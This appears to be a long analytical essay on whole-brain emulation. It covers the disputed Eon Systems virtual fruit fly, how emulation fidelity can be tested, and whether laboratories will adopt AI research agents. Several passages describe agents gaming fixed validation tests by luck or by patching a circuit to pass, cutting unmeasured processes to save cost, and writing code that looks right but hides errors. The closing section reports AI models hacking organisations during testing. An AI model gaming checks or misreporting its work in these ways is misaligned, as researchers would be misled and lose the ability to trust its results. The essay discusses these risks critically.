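| Choosing the level of biological detail | No agreed score | Almost everything |

The scores depend on judgement. Aygün and colleagues note that designing a score for an open-ended problem takes expertise and creativity, and that users may have to revise it if the search does not reach the scientific goal. An agent could also propose a score, but somebody would still have to decide whether it measured what the laboratory wanted to measure.

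None of these studies demonstrates dependence, meaning that a stage cannot be completed without a general-purpose agent. Human programmers wrote the original fly pipeline and the video model of the zebrafish, and the laboratory that studied tuning curves thought it could have found the new formula itself. In these cases, AI helped mainly by trying more ideas in less time.

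## Can a fixed test show that an emulation is faithful?

The modelling work described so far produces a program that fits some data, but a laboratory must show that the program matches a particular brain before calling it an emulation. The four candidate standards are that the model behaves like the animal, shows the same neural activity, responds the same way when someone interferes with its neurons, and keeps the memories of the individual whose brain it copies. If a fixed set of tests could show that a model is faithful, an ordinary program could run them, and validation would not need a general-purpose agent.

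Behaviour is the easiest of these to check, and in 2026 a virtual fruit fly started a public dispute about how much it proves.

### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that his team had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), he called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He did not explain what the 91% measured, and the company's technical post two days later did not mention the figure. A video showed the fly walking towards banana slices, stopping to groom dust off itself, and then eating.

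The technical post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains that the company had joined three existing models:

- the Berkeley group's 2024 model of the fly brain;
- a separate network of 64 types of visual cell, which other researchers had trained on a visual task;
- NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints, with controllers trained to imitate the way real flies walk.

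The models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When a virtual leg touches sugar, for example, software activates the matching taste neurons, and the activity spreads through the brain model. The software then reads a handful of "descending neurons", which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts their firing into instructions such as "turn" or "go faster". The controllers convert these instructions into leg movements, which change what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

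So the brain model does not produce the walk. Eon's model leaves out the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated steps in a real fly. The company compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

The technical post claims much less than the announcement. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron's firing should affect the body, and describes these choices as somewhat arbitrary. The visual network's activity hardly influences what the fly does. The model has no learning, hormones, or internal states such as hunger, and it uses only a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. The team also warns against treating the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. The Decoder's *Startup claims first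 full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted at the time that only the link between brain and body was new, and that Eon had not released the code for it.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which had spent years promoting emulation, rejected the claim. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body with built-in routines for balancing, walking and grooming can hide a brain model's mistakes. A noisy or badly timed command still comes out as a normal step, so even a random signal could produce movement that looks like fly behaviour. The virtual world may also have been so simple that only one action made sense at any moment. A script with three rules (groom when dusty, eat when touching sugar, otherwise walk towards the food) might have produced much the same video.

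The foundation wants researchers to judge an emulation by how closely it matches the original, not by how well it performs. By that standard, a virtual fly that finds food faster than a real one is a worse emulation. The foundation would check whether the model's internal mechanisms, such as its compass, work like a real fly's.

Philip Shiu, lead author of the 2024 brain model and now Eon's head of engineering, accepted part of this. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he agreed that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He added that the company had wanted to show the work was exciting and no longer science fiction. Andregg has argued instead that uploading has different levels. But if any model that uses a connectome counts as a partial upload, the Berkeley model was already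 one before Eon gave it a body.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton and colleagues (2026) answered Eon with a model they knew to be wrong. They attached a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk.

1. In the fly's body, 148 sensors report the position and movement of its joints. Software mixes these signals at random and feeds them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons.
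2. The activity spreads through the worm's connectome, whose connections never change.
3. An artificial network, the decoder, converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs.
4. A training program compares the resulting movement with that of real flies and adjusts the decoder to bring the two closer together.

The virtual fly learned to walk very realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons. All the learning took place in the decoder, which needed varied signals that changed with the body's movement. The worm's network happened to provide them.

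How much a test result should count depends on how likely a bad model is to produce it too. As a ratio:

R = P(result, if the model is faithful) / P(result, if it is not)

If a decoder can produce walking from almost any network, both probabilities are close to 1. R is then also close to 1, so walking is little evidence that the brain model is right.

Brunton and colleagues expected a randomly connected network to work just as well as the worm's, but they did not test this. The journal's referees asked them to try it, and also suggested shuffling the connectome. One referee wasn't convinced that the model was meaningless, since the worm's circuits can produce rhythms and the decoder might have turned a real rhythm into steps, in which case the same method might fail for behaviour such as navigating by sight. The referee also asked how anyone could have told from its results alone that the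 model was meaningless if the brain had come from a fly, and the paper doesn't explain how.

The sphinx also differs from Eon's fly in how brain and body connect. Brunton and colleagues trained the connection. According to Eon's post, its team set the connection by hand and trained only the body's controllers, but The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a score) to connect brain and body. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told the magazine that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model was more accurate than a random network.

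Other researchers train the connectome model itself. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fly's wiring as the layout of a controller and trains it by reinforcement learning, with stable results on several kinds of movement. This may be a good way to control a virtual body, but it is even weaker evidence of fidelity, because training can adjust the model's internal parameters until the behaviour looks right.

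### Three circuits with the same behaviour

The trade-off between synapse strength and gain, which limits what recordings can reveal, limits tests of behaviour too. A very small circuit shows how. Suppose an input x reaches one hidden neuron, which multiplies it by a gain a. The next connection multiplies the result by a gain b:

h = a · x and y = b · h = a · b · x

Here h is the activity of the hidden neuron and y is the output. The table shows three versions of the circuit, each with an input of 1. In the last column, the experimenter also stimulates the hidden neuron directly, adding 1 to its activity.

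| a | b | Output | Hidden activity | Output with stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

In all three circuits, the output is six times the input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, however many inputs it uses. Stimulating the hidden neuron directly would distinguish them, because the extra output equals b. Recording the hidden neuron would also work, but only if the recording measured activity in absolute units. Many recordings show only that a cell has become brighter, on a scale that differs from cell to cell, so all three circuits could give the same reading.

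In a larger network of this kind, a modeller can double all the gains leading into any hidden neuron and halve all those leading out without changing the behaviour. A network with 100,000 hidden neurons therefore has 100,000 independent scaling factors that can't be determined from behaviour. A connectome doesn't determine them either, since all three circuits in the table have the same wiring.

Real neurons are more complicated than this, so the trade-offs are less exact. Still, Lueckmann and colleagues' search on the simulated zebrafish found models that had the wrong connections but predicted familiar patterns well.

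The Berkeley model, which Eon used, gets around the problem by assuming that every synapse has the same strength, so the effect of one neuron on another depends only on how many synapses join them and whether they excite or inhibit. *Connectomes*, a review, describes such a simulation as a twin of the wiring under assumed dynamics, and notes that the strength of a connection probably does not increase linearly with the number of synapses. The assumption selects one of the many possible circuits, but gives no reason to think that the real fly has that one.

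### The right behaviour with the wrong activity

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the experiment that critics of the Eon fly had asked for. They used a connectome of both the brain and the nerve cord, kept the Berkeley model's parameters, and trained nothing to connect the network to its body. For a control, they changed each neuron's partners but kept the number and signs of its connections.

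Twenty virtual flies searched nine arenas for a total of 32 odour sources. They reached 95% of the sources with the measured wiring and 18% with the shuffled wiring, while a random walk reached about 7%. Finding odour sources is much better evidence than the sphinx's walk, because a network with the wrong wiring usually fails.

It still isn't evidence that the model steers as a fly does. The researchers wrote a rule that calculates each turn from the difference in odour between left and right. Apart from one pair of steering neurons, the brain's main contribution to the rule is a single number that represents how attractive the odour is. The number comes from the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about smells. When the researchers deleted the entire mushroom body in a simpler arena and fixed the number close to its normal value, the simulated flies still found every source.

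The activity inside the mushroom body was also wrong. In a real fly, 5–10% of the mushroom body's main neurons, the Kenyon cells, respond to a given odour. In the model, 68% did, and about as many kept firing after the odour had gone. A test that counted only the odour sources would not have detected this.

Comparing neural activity is therefore a stricter standard, but the laboratory has to decide how close a match it needs, because two healthy brains of the same species respond differently to the same stimulus. In the podcast interview *BI 209 Aran Nayebi* (Brain Inspired, 2025), Carnegie Mellon researcher Aran Nayebi proposes a "NeuroAI Turing Test" that compares internal activity as well as behaviour and takes this variation into account. That is a sensible standard for a model of a species, but it may be too lenient for an emulation of an individual. If a model passes whenever it is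 as close to the original as another fly would be, a perfect copy of that other fly would also pass.

Activity can also be right for the wrong reason. Minnick and colleagues made the model's response to odours realistic by reducing the output of one class of cells to 15% of its original strength. A typical odour then activated 6.8% of the Kenyon cells. In a real fly, a large inhibitory neuron called APL helps to keep this number low. But software had wrongly predicted from the microscope images that APL uses an excitatory chemical, and the researchers kept that prediction to test the connectome as it stood. So the adjusted model has a realistic number of active cells even though its APL neuron excites cells that it should inhibit.

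### Interfering with the neurons

A perturbation test can find an error like this. In the unadjusted model, silencing one of the two APL cells reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 61%. In a real fly, silencing an inhibitory neuron should have the opposite effect.

Minnick and colleagues also carried out 15 perturbation tests on pathways whose role in the fly is well established. In each test they stimulated one group of neurons and checked whether a known target responded. They wrote down the measure and the pass mark in advance, and repeated the test on shuffled wiring. The model passed seven tests, failed four and gave mixed results on the other four. For example, a neuron called the giant fibre makes a fly jump away from danger, but in the model it could not activate the motor neuron for the jump. An electrical synapse joins the two cells in the animal, but the connectome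 records only chemical synapses. When the researchers added an electrical connection by hand, the pathway worked.

Writing the criteria in advance stopped the researchers from adjusting them to suit the results, but it didn't guarantee that the criteria were right. One test concerned DNa02, a neuron that turns a walking fly towards the side on which it is active. To pass, the model had to show more activity in the leg motor neurons on that side, and it did. But in the virtual body, extra activity on one side turns the fly the wrong way, towards the other side.

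This happened because the model's leg neurons were silent before the test. In a real fly, DNa02 shortens the strides on its own side, but a silent network has no activity to reduce. When the researchers gave every neuron a little background input, DNa02 correctly lowered the activity on its own side. But the model, which had passed earlier with the wrong effect, now narrowly failed, falling short of the pass mark by 0.004 firings per second for the left-hand neuron.

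In the model, sugar neurons also activated the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. This success is not independent, because the Berkeley group had chosen their one adjustable number, the strength of a synapse, so that sugar would activate this neuron. The new test used another fly's connectome and a shuffled control, so the result is still informative.

Testing neurons one at a time can be misleading. Minnick and colleagues silenced 11 types of excitatory cell in the model's smell pathway. The effects of silencing each type separately suggested that 40% of the Kenyon cells would stay active when all 11 were silenced together, but only 3% did. No laboratory can try every perturbation, however. A brain with 140,000 neurons has about 9.8 billion pairs, and each pair might behave differently when the animal is hungry, asleep or frightened.

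### The memories of one individual

A model could pass all these tests and still reproduce only a generic fly. An upload in the popular sense also has to preserve what one individual has learned. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that synapses missed during reconstruction could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia does. The loss might not affect walking or feeding.

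Researchers could test for simple memories in flies by training one fly to avoid odour A and another to avoid odour B, preserving both brains, and checking whether the model of each brain avoids the odour its fly was trained to avoid. Eon's demonstration did not test this, and Andregg says that his model fly cannot form new long-term memories.

Even a simple memory test needs careful controls. Minnick and colleagues simulated learning by weakening certain synapses of the Kenyon cells when an odour came together with a punishment signal. Afterwards, none of the 20 trained flies went to the odour, but neither did any of the flies that received the punishment signal without the odour, so the trained flies' avoidance was not evidence that they remembered the pairing. The Kenyon cells were firing all the time, so punishment weakened their synapses even without the odour. The flies learned to avoid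 the odour paired with punishment only in the adjusted model, where activity depended more on the odour.

With people, it is hard to find memories that a tester can check, because somebody must already have a record of the event, such as a diary or a relative's account. If the builders have access to the same record, they could train a model to repeat it, like the language model in the 2025 emulation report that imitates a diarist. Private memories are harder to fake, but nobody else can confirm them. A person could reduce this problem by memorizing something new before preservation, such as a list of random words, and leaving a copy in a sealed envelope. If the emulation recalled the list, that would show that one recent memory had survived, but not that forty-year-old memories had.

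### Why the tests have to grow

The case for fixed tests is strongest while methods are immature. *Carboncopies Research* presents the Brain Emulation Challenge as the Carboncopies Foundation's main project. Software generates virtual brain tissue containing a network that the organisers know completely. Competitors receive data from this tissue and try to build a working emulation from it. The organisers can then score the emulation against the original network and tell the competitors where they went wrong.

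The foundation takes ImageNet as its example, a collection of labelled pictures that gave computer-vision researchers a common target and helped the field advance quickly. Emulation has no equivalent yet, and one could help considerably. When an emulation of a real brain fails, the cause might be a missed synapse, a wrong parameter or a faulty measurement of the animal, and researchers may never find out which. In virtual tissue, they can look up the answer. Laboratories can also compare their methods on the same data, which they could not do with the Eon fly.

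But virtual tissue contains only what its designers put into it. If they left out electrical synapses, a method that ignored them could score perfectly and then fail on the giant fibre. The foundation plans to make the data more realistic and complex in each round, so the Challenge is a series of fixed tests.

That seems the right approach for real brains too. A single clear failure can show that a model is wrong, but a pass rules out only the errors the test could have detected. If the circuit in the table had a second hidden neuron that responded only to inputs above 10, a model missing only that neuron would still get a perfect score on tests with inputs from 0 to 10. More tests in that range wouldn't reveal the error, and the researchers might have no reason to try 11 until something went wrong.

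Old tests should remain in use when researchers add new ones. Minnick and colleagues propose adding missing features to their model one at a time, such as electrical synapses or background activity, and scoring each version on the same tests. This would show whether a change that repairs one pathway damages another. Linssen and Koene want legal and ethical standards to include a minimum set of tests, covering both neural dynamics and the skills of the emulated individual. Such a set could work well as a minimum requirement if regulators did not treat it as proof of fidelity.

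A narrow program can run the tests, but extending them takes broader understanding. Here, human researchers had to notice that DNa02 had passed for the wrong reason, connect this with the silent leg neurons, and think of adding background activity. An agent might be able to help, although the agents in the fly-behaviour study judged their own results poorly when they weren't given a measure of success.

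### When an agent knows the score

A test becomes less informative once an agent uses it to choose the model. Suppose a validation suite consists of ten yes-or-no questions about what happens when researchers silence particular neurons. A model that guesses has one chance in 1,024 of answering all ten correctly. If an agent tries 1,000 models that guess independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is

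1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62.

An AI agent that tries a thousand models against the same ten yes/no questions can find one that passes by luck, because a model that guesses has one chance in 1,024 of answering all ten correctly. The agent's report that its best model passed every test would then be true, even though nothing had been learned about the brain. A thousand attempts is realistic for a search like Google's ERA. Real candidates are neither independent nor pure guesses, so the actual odds will differ. On ten questions held out of the search, the lucky model would again have only one chance in 1,024 of passing. This is one reason why the people who build a model should not control its final test.

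An agent can also pass a fixed test without luck, by patching a wrong circuit until it gives the required output. If the true circuit in the table has gains of 2 and 3, its output under stimulation is 9. An agent whose circuit has gains of 1 and 6 gets 12. It could correct the gains, or it could add a rule that subtracts 3 whenever someone stimulates the hidden neuron. Both changes produce the required 9, so the patched circuit's error stays hidden as long as the test stays the same. If the tester doubles the stimulation, the true circuit gives 12 and the patched one gives 15.

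Hobbyists provided a harmless example in September 2026, after Janelia released its connectome of the male fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examines a series of online demonstrations, including one in which the connectome appears to play a rhythm game. Its creator acknowledged that it was overtrained on one piece of music and did not work on others. Mineault found that in some of the other projects, a flexible trained program produced so much of the result that the connectome was "beside the point".

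Linssen and Koene suggest that developers first define a measure of fidelity and then look for the model that scores highest within a given budget. They also point out that some biological processes, such as those involved in a cell's metabolism, may have effects that are very hard to detect without a specific test. If the test suite lacks that test, simulating the process costs money without raising the score. An agent told to save money would therefore remove the process from the model, and the score would not show the loss.

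Fresh data are the best protection, and some are easy to get. The organisers of the Brain Emulation Challenge can generate new tissue for every round, and a fly laboratory can test a model's general predictions on new flies. But researchers can't collect fresh data from a particular animal once its brain is in fixative. If they later discover a new kind of failure, they can only use the recordings, perturbations and memory tests they made while the animal was alive. Each time an agent uses some of those data to improve the model, fewer remain for an independent check.

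## Would emulation laboratories adopt agents for speed?

A laboratory with years of analysis ahead of it may want agents even if the agents are bad at judging their own work. Two research institutes that supply data for emulation have already agreed to develop agents. There is much less evidence from companies that are trying to build emulations.

### Agents at the Allen Institute and Janelia

On 2 February, Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which runs the Janelia research campus. Both partners study the brain and other areas of biology. Neither is an emulation laboratory, but emulation researchers rely on their data and methods. Janelia, for example, produced Autoproof and the male fly connectome.

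The agents planned at Janelia would combine experimental knowledge with the laboratories' instruments and analysis software. At the Allen Institute, several specialised agents would work together. Some would combine different kinds of molecular data or model how a system changes over time, and another would help design experiments. Anthropic hopes they will reduce months of manual analysis to hours.

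The Allen Institute gave its own list of tasks eight days later: describing, cataloguing and analysing data, designing DNA, and annotation, which includes sorting brain cells into types. Annotation matters most for emulation because modellers use cell types to set parameters. A wrong label can reverse a cell's effect on its neighbours, as with the APL neuron in the fly model.

Anthropic promises to keep researchers "in control of scientific direction", while the Allen Institute calls the agents "autonomous" and expects them to perform their tasks independently. Both can be true if researchers choose the questions and agents choose the steps. But the researcher in the fish example chose the question and still lost control of what counted as a response. Anthropic adds that researchers should be able to evaluate and trace the agents' reasoning, which is a useful safeguard if somebody has time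 to do it.

Goldman (2026) interviewed people from Anthropic and the Allen Institute for the Fortune article *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*. Grace Huynh, who leads AI applications at the Allen Institute, said that many of its researchers already used tools such as Claude Code. She wanted to use AI for specific jobs, such as analyses that take months, rather than everywhere. Jonah Cool of Anthropic went further, describing scientists who want to run 100 experiments, have money for ten, and ask an agent which ones to choose.

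These announcements contain plans but no results, so they show that the institutes want agents but not that agents have saved them time. The Allen Institute can measure progress with NeuroDiscoveryBench, which it helped its sibling organisation Ai2 develop. The benchmark tests how well AI systems answer neuroscience questions by analysing data.

Individual scientists can also try such agents without a partnership. Anthropic released Claude Science, a desktop program that runs analyses on the user's own computer, on 30 June 2026. In *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher describes giving it a literature review and a small data project that had waited for more than a year. The program worked alone for a couple of hours and did not get everything right the first time. This is one person's impression on the day of release, but it suggests a common reason to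 adopt an imperfect agent, which is that the work might otherwise not get done.

### What Eon has disclosed

Eon Systems has published an account of how it built its virtual fly, in which it credits five people with the work and doesn't mention research agents. One of its job advertisements, *Research Engineer*, is for someone to train transformer models on large sets of brain data. A model trained this way for a single task would be a narrow tool.

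Eon may still use agents, since a software team could use a coding agent every day and see no reason to mention it in a post about the fly project. Much of the project was connecting existing programs, which coding agents can do well if somebody specifies exactly what each program should send and receive.

The harder problem was the link between brain and body, which was set by hand. Eon thinks more imaging or electrical recording could improve it. An agent could have helped write the interface sooner, but it could not have supplied those measurements.

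### Pressure to work faster

A workforce of fewer than 500 people is small for a field that needs microscopists, chemists, programmers, statisticians and specialists in several animals. A group that can't afford a programmer has more to gain from a coding agent than an institute with a software department.

Ambitious targets add to the pressure. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Wellcome estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse connectome alone would take up to 17 years, and Schons thinks newer methods could reduce this to about five. Eon would therefore need a much faster way to map the brain or a less demanding definition of emulation.

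AI itself gives Eon another reason to hurry. The company's stated purpose, which is also the title of its home page, is *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*. An emulation that arrives long after superintelligence may be too late to help. Like Koene, Eon assumes general AI will arrive, so it lacks the reason to refuse agents that a laboratory would have if it wanted emulation instead of general AI.

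Some funders want AI neuroscientists. In June, the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that supports research on ageing and the brain, published a proposal on its blog, *Building AI Neuroscience* (Mineault, 2026). Mineault argues that agents able to read papers, form hypotheses, analyse data and design experiments could greatly accelerate the field. Experiments on brains are expensive, so he wants to move as much of the work as possible onto computers.

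The proposal has three parts:

- atlases, which are maps complete enough to answer questions their makers did not anticipate;
- digital twins, on which agents can try out experiments;
- experiments on real subjects to test the resulting hypotheses.

Mineault says AI scientists currently have limited autonomy, but expects them to improve as coding agents did. He thinks they will still need specialised skills for neuroscience, and that building these will take more data and software engineering than one laboratory can provide.

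Emulation researchers need much of the same material. One of Mineault's examples of an atlas is FlyWire, the fly connectome used to build the Berkeley model. A laboratory seeking funding for a new connectome could therefore strengthen its application by promising to make the data easy for agents to use. Zanichelli and colleagues offer funders a different approach. In their list of possible projects, AI does bounded jobs such as searching the literature, improving segmentation and helping with proofreading.

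Researchers' own experience may persuade laboratories more than any funder could. According to the lead essay in The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought*, a theorist can now describe a model in conversation and have working code in days instead of months. An experimentalist who once needed a specialist to fit a complex statistical model can now get one, with an explanation, within an afternoon. One neuroscientist who responded to the essay has bought a Claude subscription for the whole laboratory, including the administrative assistant, and reports faster and better work.

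These are impressions from people who like the tools, not measurements, so they don't establish how much time a laboratory saves after finding and correcting the mistakes. But a researcher who has seen an agent finish a three-month job in a few days is unlikely to wait for a controlled study before using it again.

### Gwern's argument that agents beat tools

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that such pressure makes any plan to rely on tools unstable. His economic argument is that a system can't run faster than a person who has to approve its every action. If human decisions account for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast, so a rival who removes the human has a large advantage. The owner may even prefer an agent that is worse in other respects.

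Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns more if it can choose which data to study, how long to spend on a problem and what to measure next. He adds a short proof that an agent performs at least as well as a tool, since it can always choose to do nothing except report its answer, and performs better where other actions help.

The economic argument applies only partly to emulation. Branwen is writing about markets and armies, where a slow competitor soon loses. Emulation has no established market, and many of its laboratories share their data. They compete for grants and credit, so speed still matters, but a group that finishes a year later can usually continue its work.

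His history of computer-assisted chess shows another difference. At first, strong human players chose most of the moves and used a program to catch blunders. Later they chose among moves suggested by several programs. From about 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, and they now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Every game had a result, so players could find out when their judgement had stopped helping, but a laboratory that lets an agent decide which biological details to include may not get a clear result for years.

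This should make laboratories more cautious, but it may not. In Branwen's example of military drones, the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots, and he saw signs that operational pressure was turning human control into a formality. A small emulation team with more analyses than it can read would also be tempted to let human review become a formality, even without a competitor.

Recent successes also suggest that agents will spread unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most discoveries made with AI in recent months came in fields where people can verify results fairly quickly, such as mathematics. Some brain research is of this kind, including the prediction of recorded activity, but experiments on living animals are slow to repeat.

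The argument about intelligence is stronger, but it doesn't require a general-purpose agent. Suppose a researcher wants to find which of 1,024 current levels is the weakest that makes a neuron fire. Trying them in order could take more than 1,000 tests. If she tries the middle level, discards the half that can't contain the answer and repeats, she needs ten. Neurons respond unreliably, so she would have to repeat some tests under either method, but choosing each test based on the previous result would still save a lot of time. A program a few lines long can make that choice. Branwen's point therefore supports narrow closed-loop systems like Adam at least as well as it supports a language model that runs the whole study.

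As Branwen states, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting won't help. Current agents don't always meet this condition. In the fly-behaviour study, some agents would have tracked the flies better if they had stopped after their first attempt.

Agents can also use narrow tools, as in NS-Copilot. A laboratory that adopted such an agent could use narrow tools more than before, although the agent would now choose the tools.

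Branwen expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, though he accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters could delay adoption. For emulation laboratories, this makes agents most attractive in programming and data analysis, where a laboratory can often undo a mistake, and less attractive wherever a mistake could destroy tissue.

### How much time could an agent save?

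Faster analysis helps less if the laboratory spends most of its time collecting data. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that improving emulations mainly requires more and better experimental data, rather than better hardware or algorithms. They estimate that researchers' capacity to acquire data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, but no laboratory has yet recorded even the worm's whole brain.

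A simple illustration shows how much this matters. Suppose a project needs five years of imaging, the time Wellcome estimated for a mouse brain with 20 microscopes, followed by two years of analysis. The two years are an assumption, and they presuppose that narrow tools have already removed most of the proofreading. If an agent makes the analysis s times faster, the project takes

T = 5 + 2/s years.

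| Speed of analysis | Time for analysis | Whole project | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 years | 7 years | none |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 6 years | 1 year |
| Ten times as fast | 0.2 years | 5.2 years | 1.8 years |
| A hundred times as fast | 0.02 years | 5.02 years | 1.98 years |
| Instant | 0 | 5 years | 2 years |

A tenfold increase in the speed of analysis therefore shortens the project by about a quarter. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Branwen uses to argue for removing people from the process, but here it also limits what removing them can achieve. Doubling the speed saves a year, while going from ten times as fast to instant saves only about ten more weeks.

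The laboratory can therefore keep people involved and still save time. If they spent six months checking the agent's analysis, the project would take 5.7 years, 1.3 years less than without the agent. They could spend up to 1.8 years on checks before the agent no longer saved any time.

An agent would save less time if the laboratory analysed the first images while it was still collecting the rest. With enough staff and computers, the laboratory might finish the analysis soon after the imaging ended, even without an agent.

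Other projects could save much more time. Suppose a team needs one year to record from a small animal and four years to analyse the recordings. Speeding up the analysis tenfold would reduce the total from five years to 1.4. A team that works entirely with published data, as Eon nearly did for its fly, spends no time on collection. Small groups that build models from other people's data are therefore probably the most tempted to hand work to agents.

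Agents could also save time by helping laboratories choose better experiments. Suppose ten of the 100 experiments in Cool's example would answer an important question. A laboratory that picked ten experiments at random would run one of these on average. If an agent's top ten included three, the laboratory could run all three with the same microscopes and animals. Faster analysis alone could not achieve this, because it doesn't change which data the laboratory collects.

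But this benefit is also hard to verify. The laboratory would see results from only the ten experiments it ran, so it might not notice if the agent had overlooked the most important one among the 90 it rejected. A laboratory could test the agent by asking it to rank old experiments with known results, as long as those results were not in the model's training data.

A summary in The Transmitter's *Artificial intelligence* attributes the first large general models of the brain to areas of neuroscience that had slowly developed common standards, so that data from different sources fitted together. The Allen Institute's planned agents could take over much of the labour of describing data, but they can't work out how hungry an animal was if nobody recorded it.

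Researchers may adopt agents even when doing so saves the whole project little time. A doctoral student who uses an agent to get a model running in a week instead of three months benefits from the full saving, even though another team still has to do the five years of imaging. Since the student usually decides which software to use, a laboratory could come to rely on agents without calculating whether they would help finish the emulation sooner.

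### What might hold laboratories back

Price is unlikely to stop emulation laboratories from adopting agents. A subscription costs very little compared with a microscope or a salary, and Anthropic gives some leading researchers free credits to use its models. In one of the company's own examples, Claude Opus 5 received two datasets of raw chemical measurements from a contract laboratory, with a two-sentence request. It returned finished results in 23 minutes for one dataset and 19 for the other, and its purity figure almost exactly matched the laboratory's. A full search through thousands of candidate brain models could cost much more than a subscription, but paying people to write those models would too.

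Unreliable results are a better reason to hesitate, since all the agents that attempted the complete fly analysis failed. A commentator in The Transmitter warns that language models regularly write code that seems to test the researcher's idea but contains hidden errors or assumptions. Such code is worse than code that crashes, because the laboratory gets an answer it has no obvious reason to doubt.

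Checking an agent's work often takes less time than doing the work by hand. If an agent takes an afternoon to build a stage of an analysis that would take a person three months, an expert can spend two weeks testing it and still finish far sooner. The laboratory loses this advantage only if the code is so poor that the expert has to start again.

After several years of using agents to save time on programming, a laboratory could have nobody on its staff who can check the programs. The Transmitter's essay argues that theorists come to understand a model by building it piece by piece, and that students who skip this may never learn to see its gaps. Another commentator thinks the risk extends beyond students, because academic careers already reward publishing models more than understanding them.

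Large institutes have a strong reputational reason to be careful. Hundreds of groups may build on a cell atlas or a connectome, so a systematic labelling error would spread into all their models and eventually embarrass the institute that made it. Cool told Goldman that faster work at such institutes benefits science as a whole, but mistakes there would affect science just as widely.

A start-up has different incentives, because an impressive demonstration can attract staff and money long before anyone has tested its fidelity. Critics attacked Eon for saying it had uploaded a fly, yet the company wrote two days later that it was pleasantly surprised by the attention. Even honest errors can persist. The essay in The Transmitter describes coronium, an element that nineteenth-century scientists inferred from a real spectroscope observation. Physicists and chemists took decades to establish that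 it did not exist.

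## Would the agents bring back the danger that emulation was meant to avoid?

A laboratory that hands much of its work to agents may end up relying on the kind of AI that some supporters of emulation hoped to do without. The argument that this would bring the danger back has three premises:

1. Emulation is a safer path than AGI because it needs no general, goal-directed AI.
2. Research agents are general and goal-directed in the sense that makes AGI dangerous.
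3. Using these agents in emulation research creates the danger, feeds it or requires somebody to keep it going.

If all three are true, using agents costs emulation its safety advantage. Each of them needs qualifying, though.

### Supporters who expect general AI anyway

Only some supporters want emulation in order to avoid general AI. Others, like Koene and Eon Systems, assume that general AI will arrive, and a neuroscientist may want a brain model for testing drugs. Using agents doesn't defeat the purpose for these supporters.

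Current forecasts also give little hope that emulation will come before AGI. A 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Schons's optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, but he says the human one could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

The safety argument also claims that an emulation would have the values of the person whose brain it copies. An agent's help need not undermine this, because the values come from the brain and not from whoever wrote the software. But this requires the builders to actually copy the brain, and they may be tempted to invent substitutes for parts they can't measure. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns against filling such gaps by training a model until its overall performance looks right. The result might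 resemble the person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, because it would learn from experience in a way that no human does.

Automated searches make substitutes like this easy to find, as ERA's zebrafish programs without synapses show. But people can also fill a gap this way with a narrow network, so avoiding agents would not remove the problem.

### Goals that people set

Most research agents run on general-purpose models, so they are general. They are also goal-directed in the limited sense that they choose their own steps towards a goal. But the traditional worry about AGI is about a system that keeps its own goals from one task to the next and resists attempts to change them. The agents built for neuroscience work for minutes or hours on a goal set by a person, and BrainPilot has no goal left to pursue after it delivers its report.

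This difference matters, but an agent can cause harm without having goals of its own. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan of the security firm NyxLab says people should expect trouble if they give an AI a goal and let it decide how to achieve it. The AI may achieve the goal in a way nobody intended. Agents also work alone for longer than they used to. According to Anthropic (2026), the test runs PBS reported on were among seven that each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

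The second premise is therefore well supported if the danger is an agent that pursues its task too single-mindedly, but much less evidence supports it if the danger is an agent with lasting ambitions.

### Renting a model that already exists

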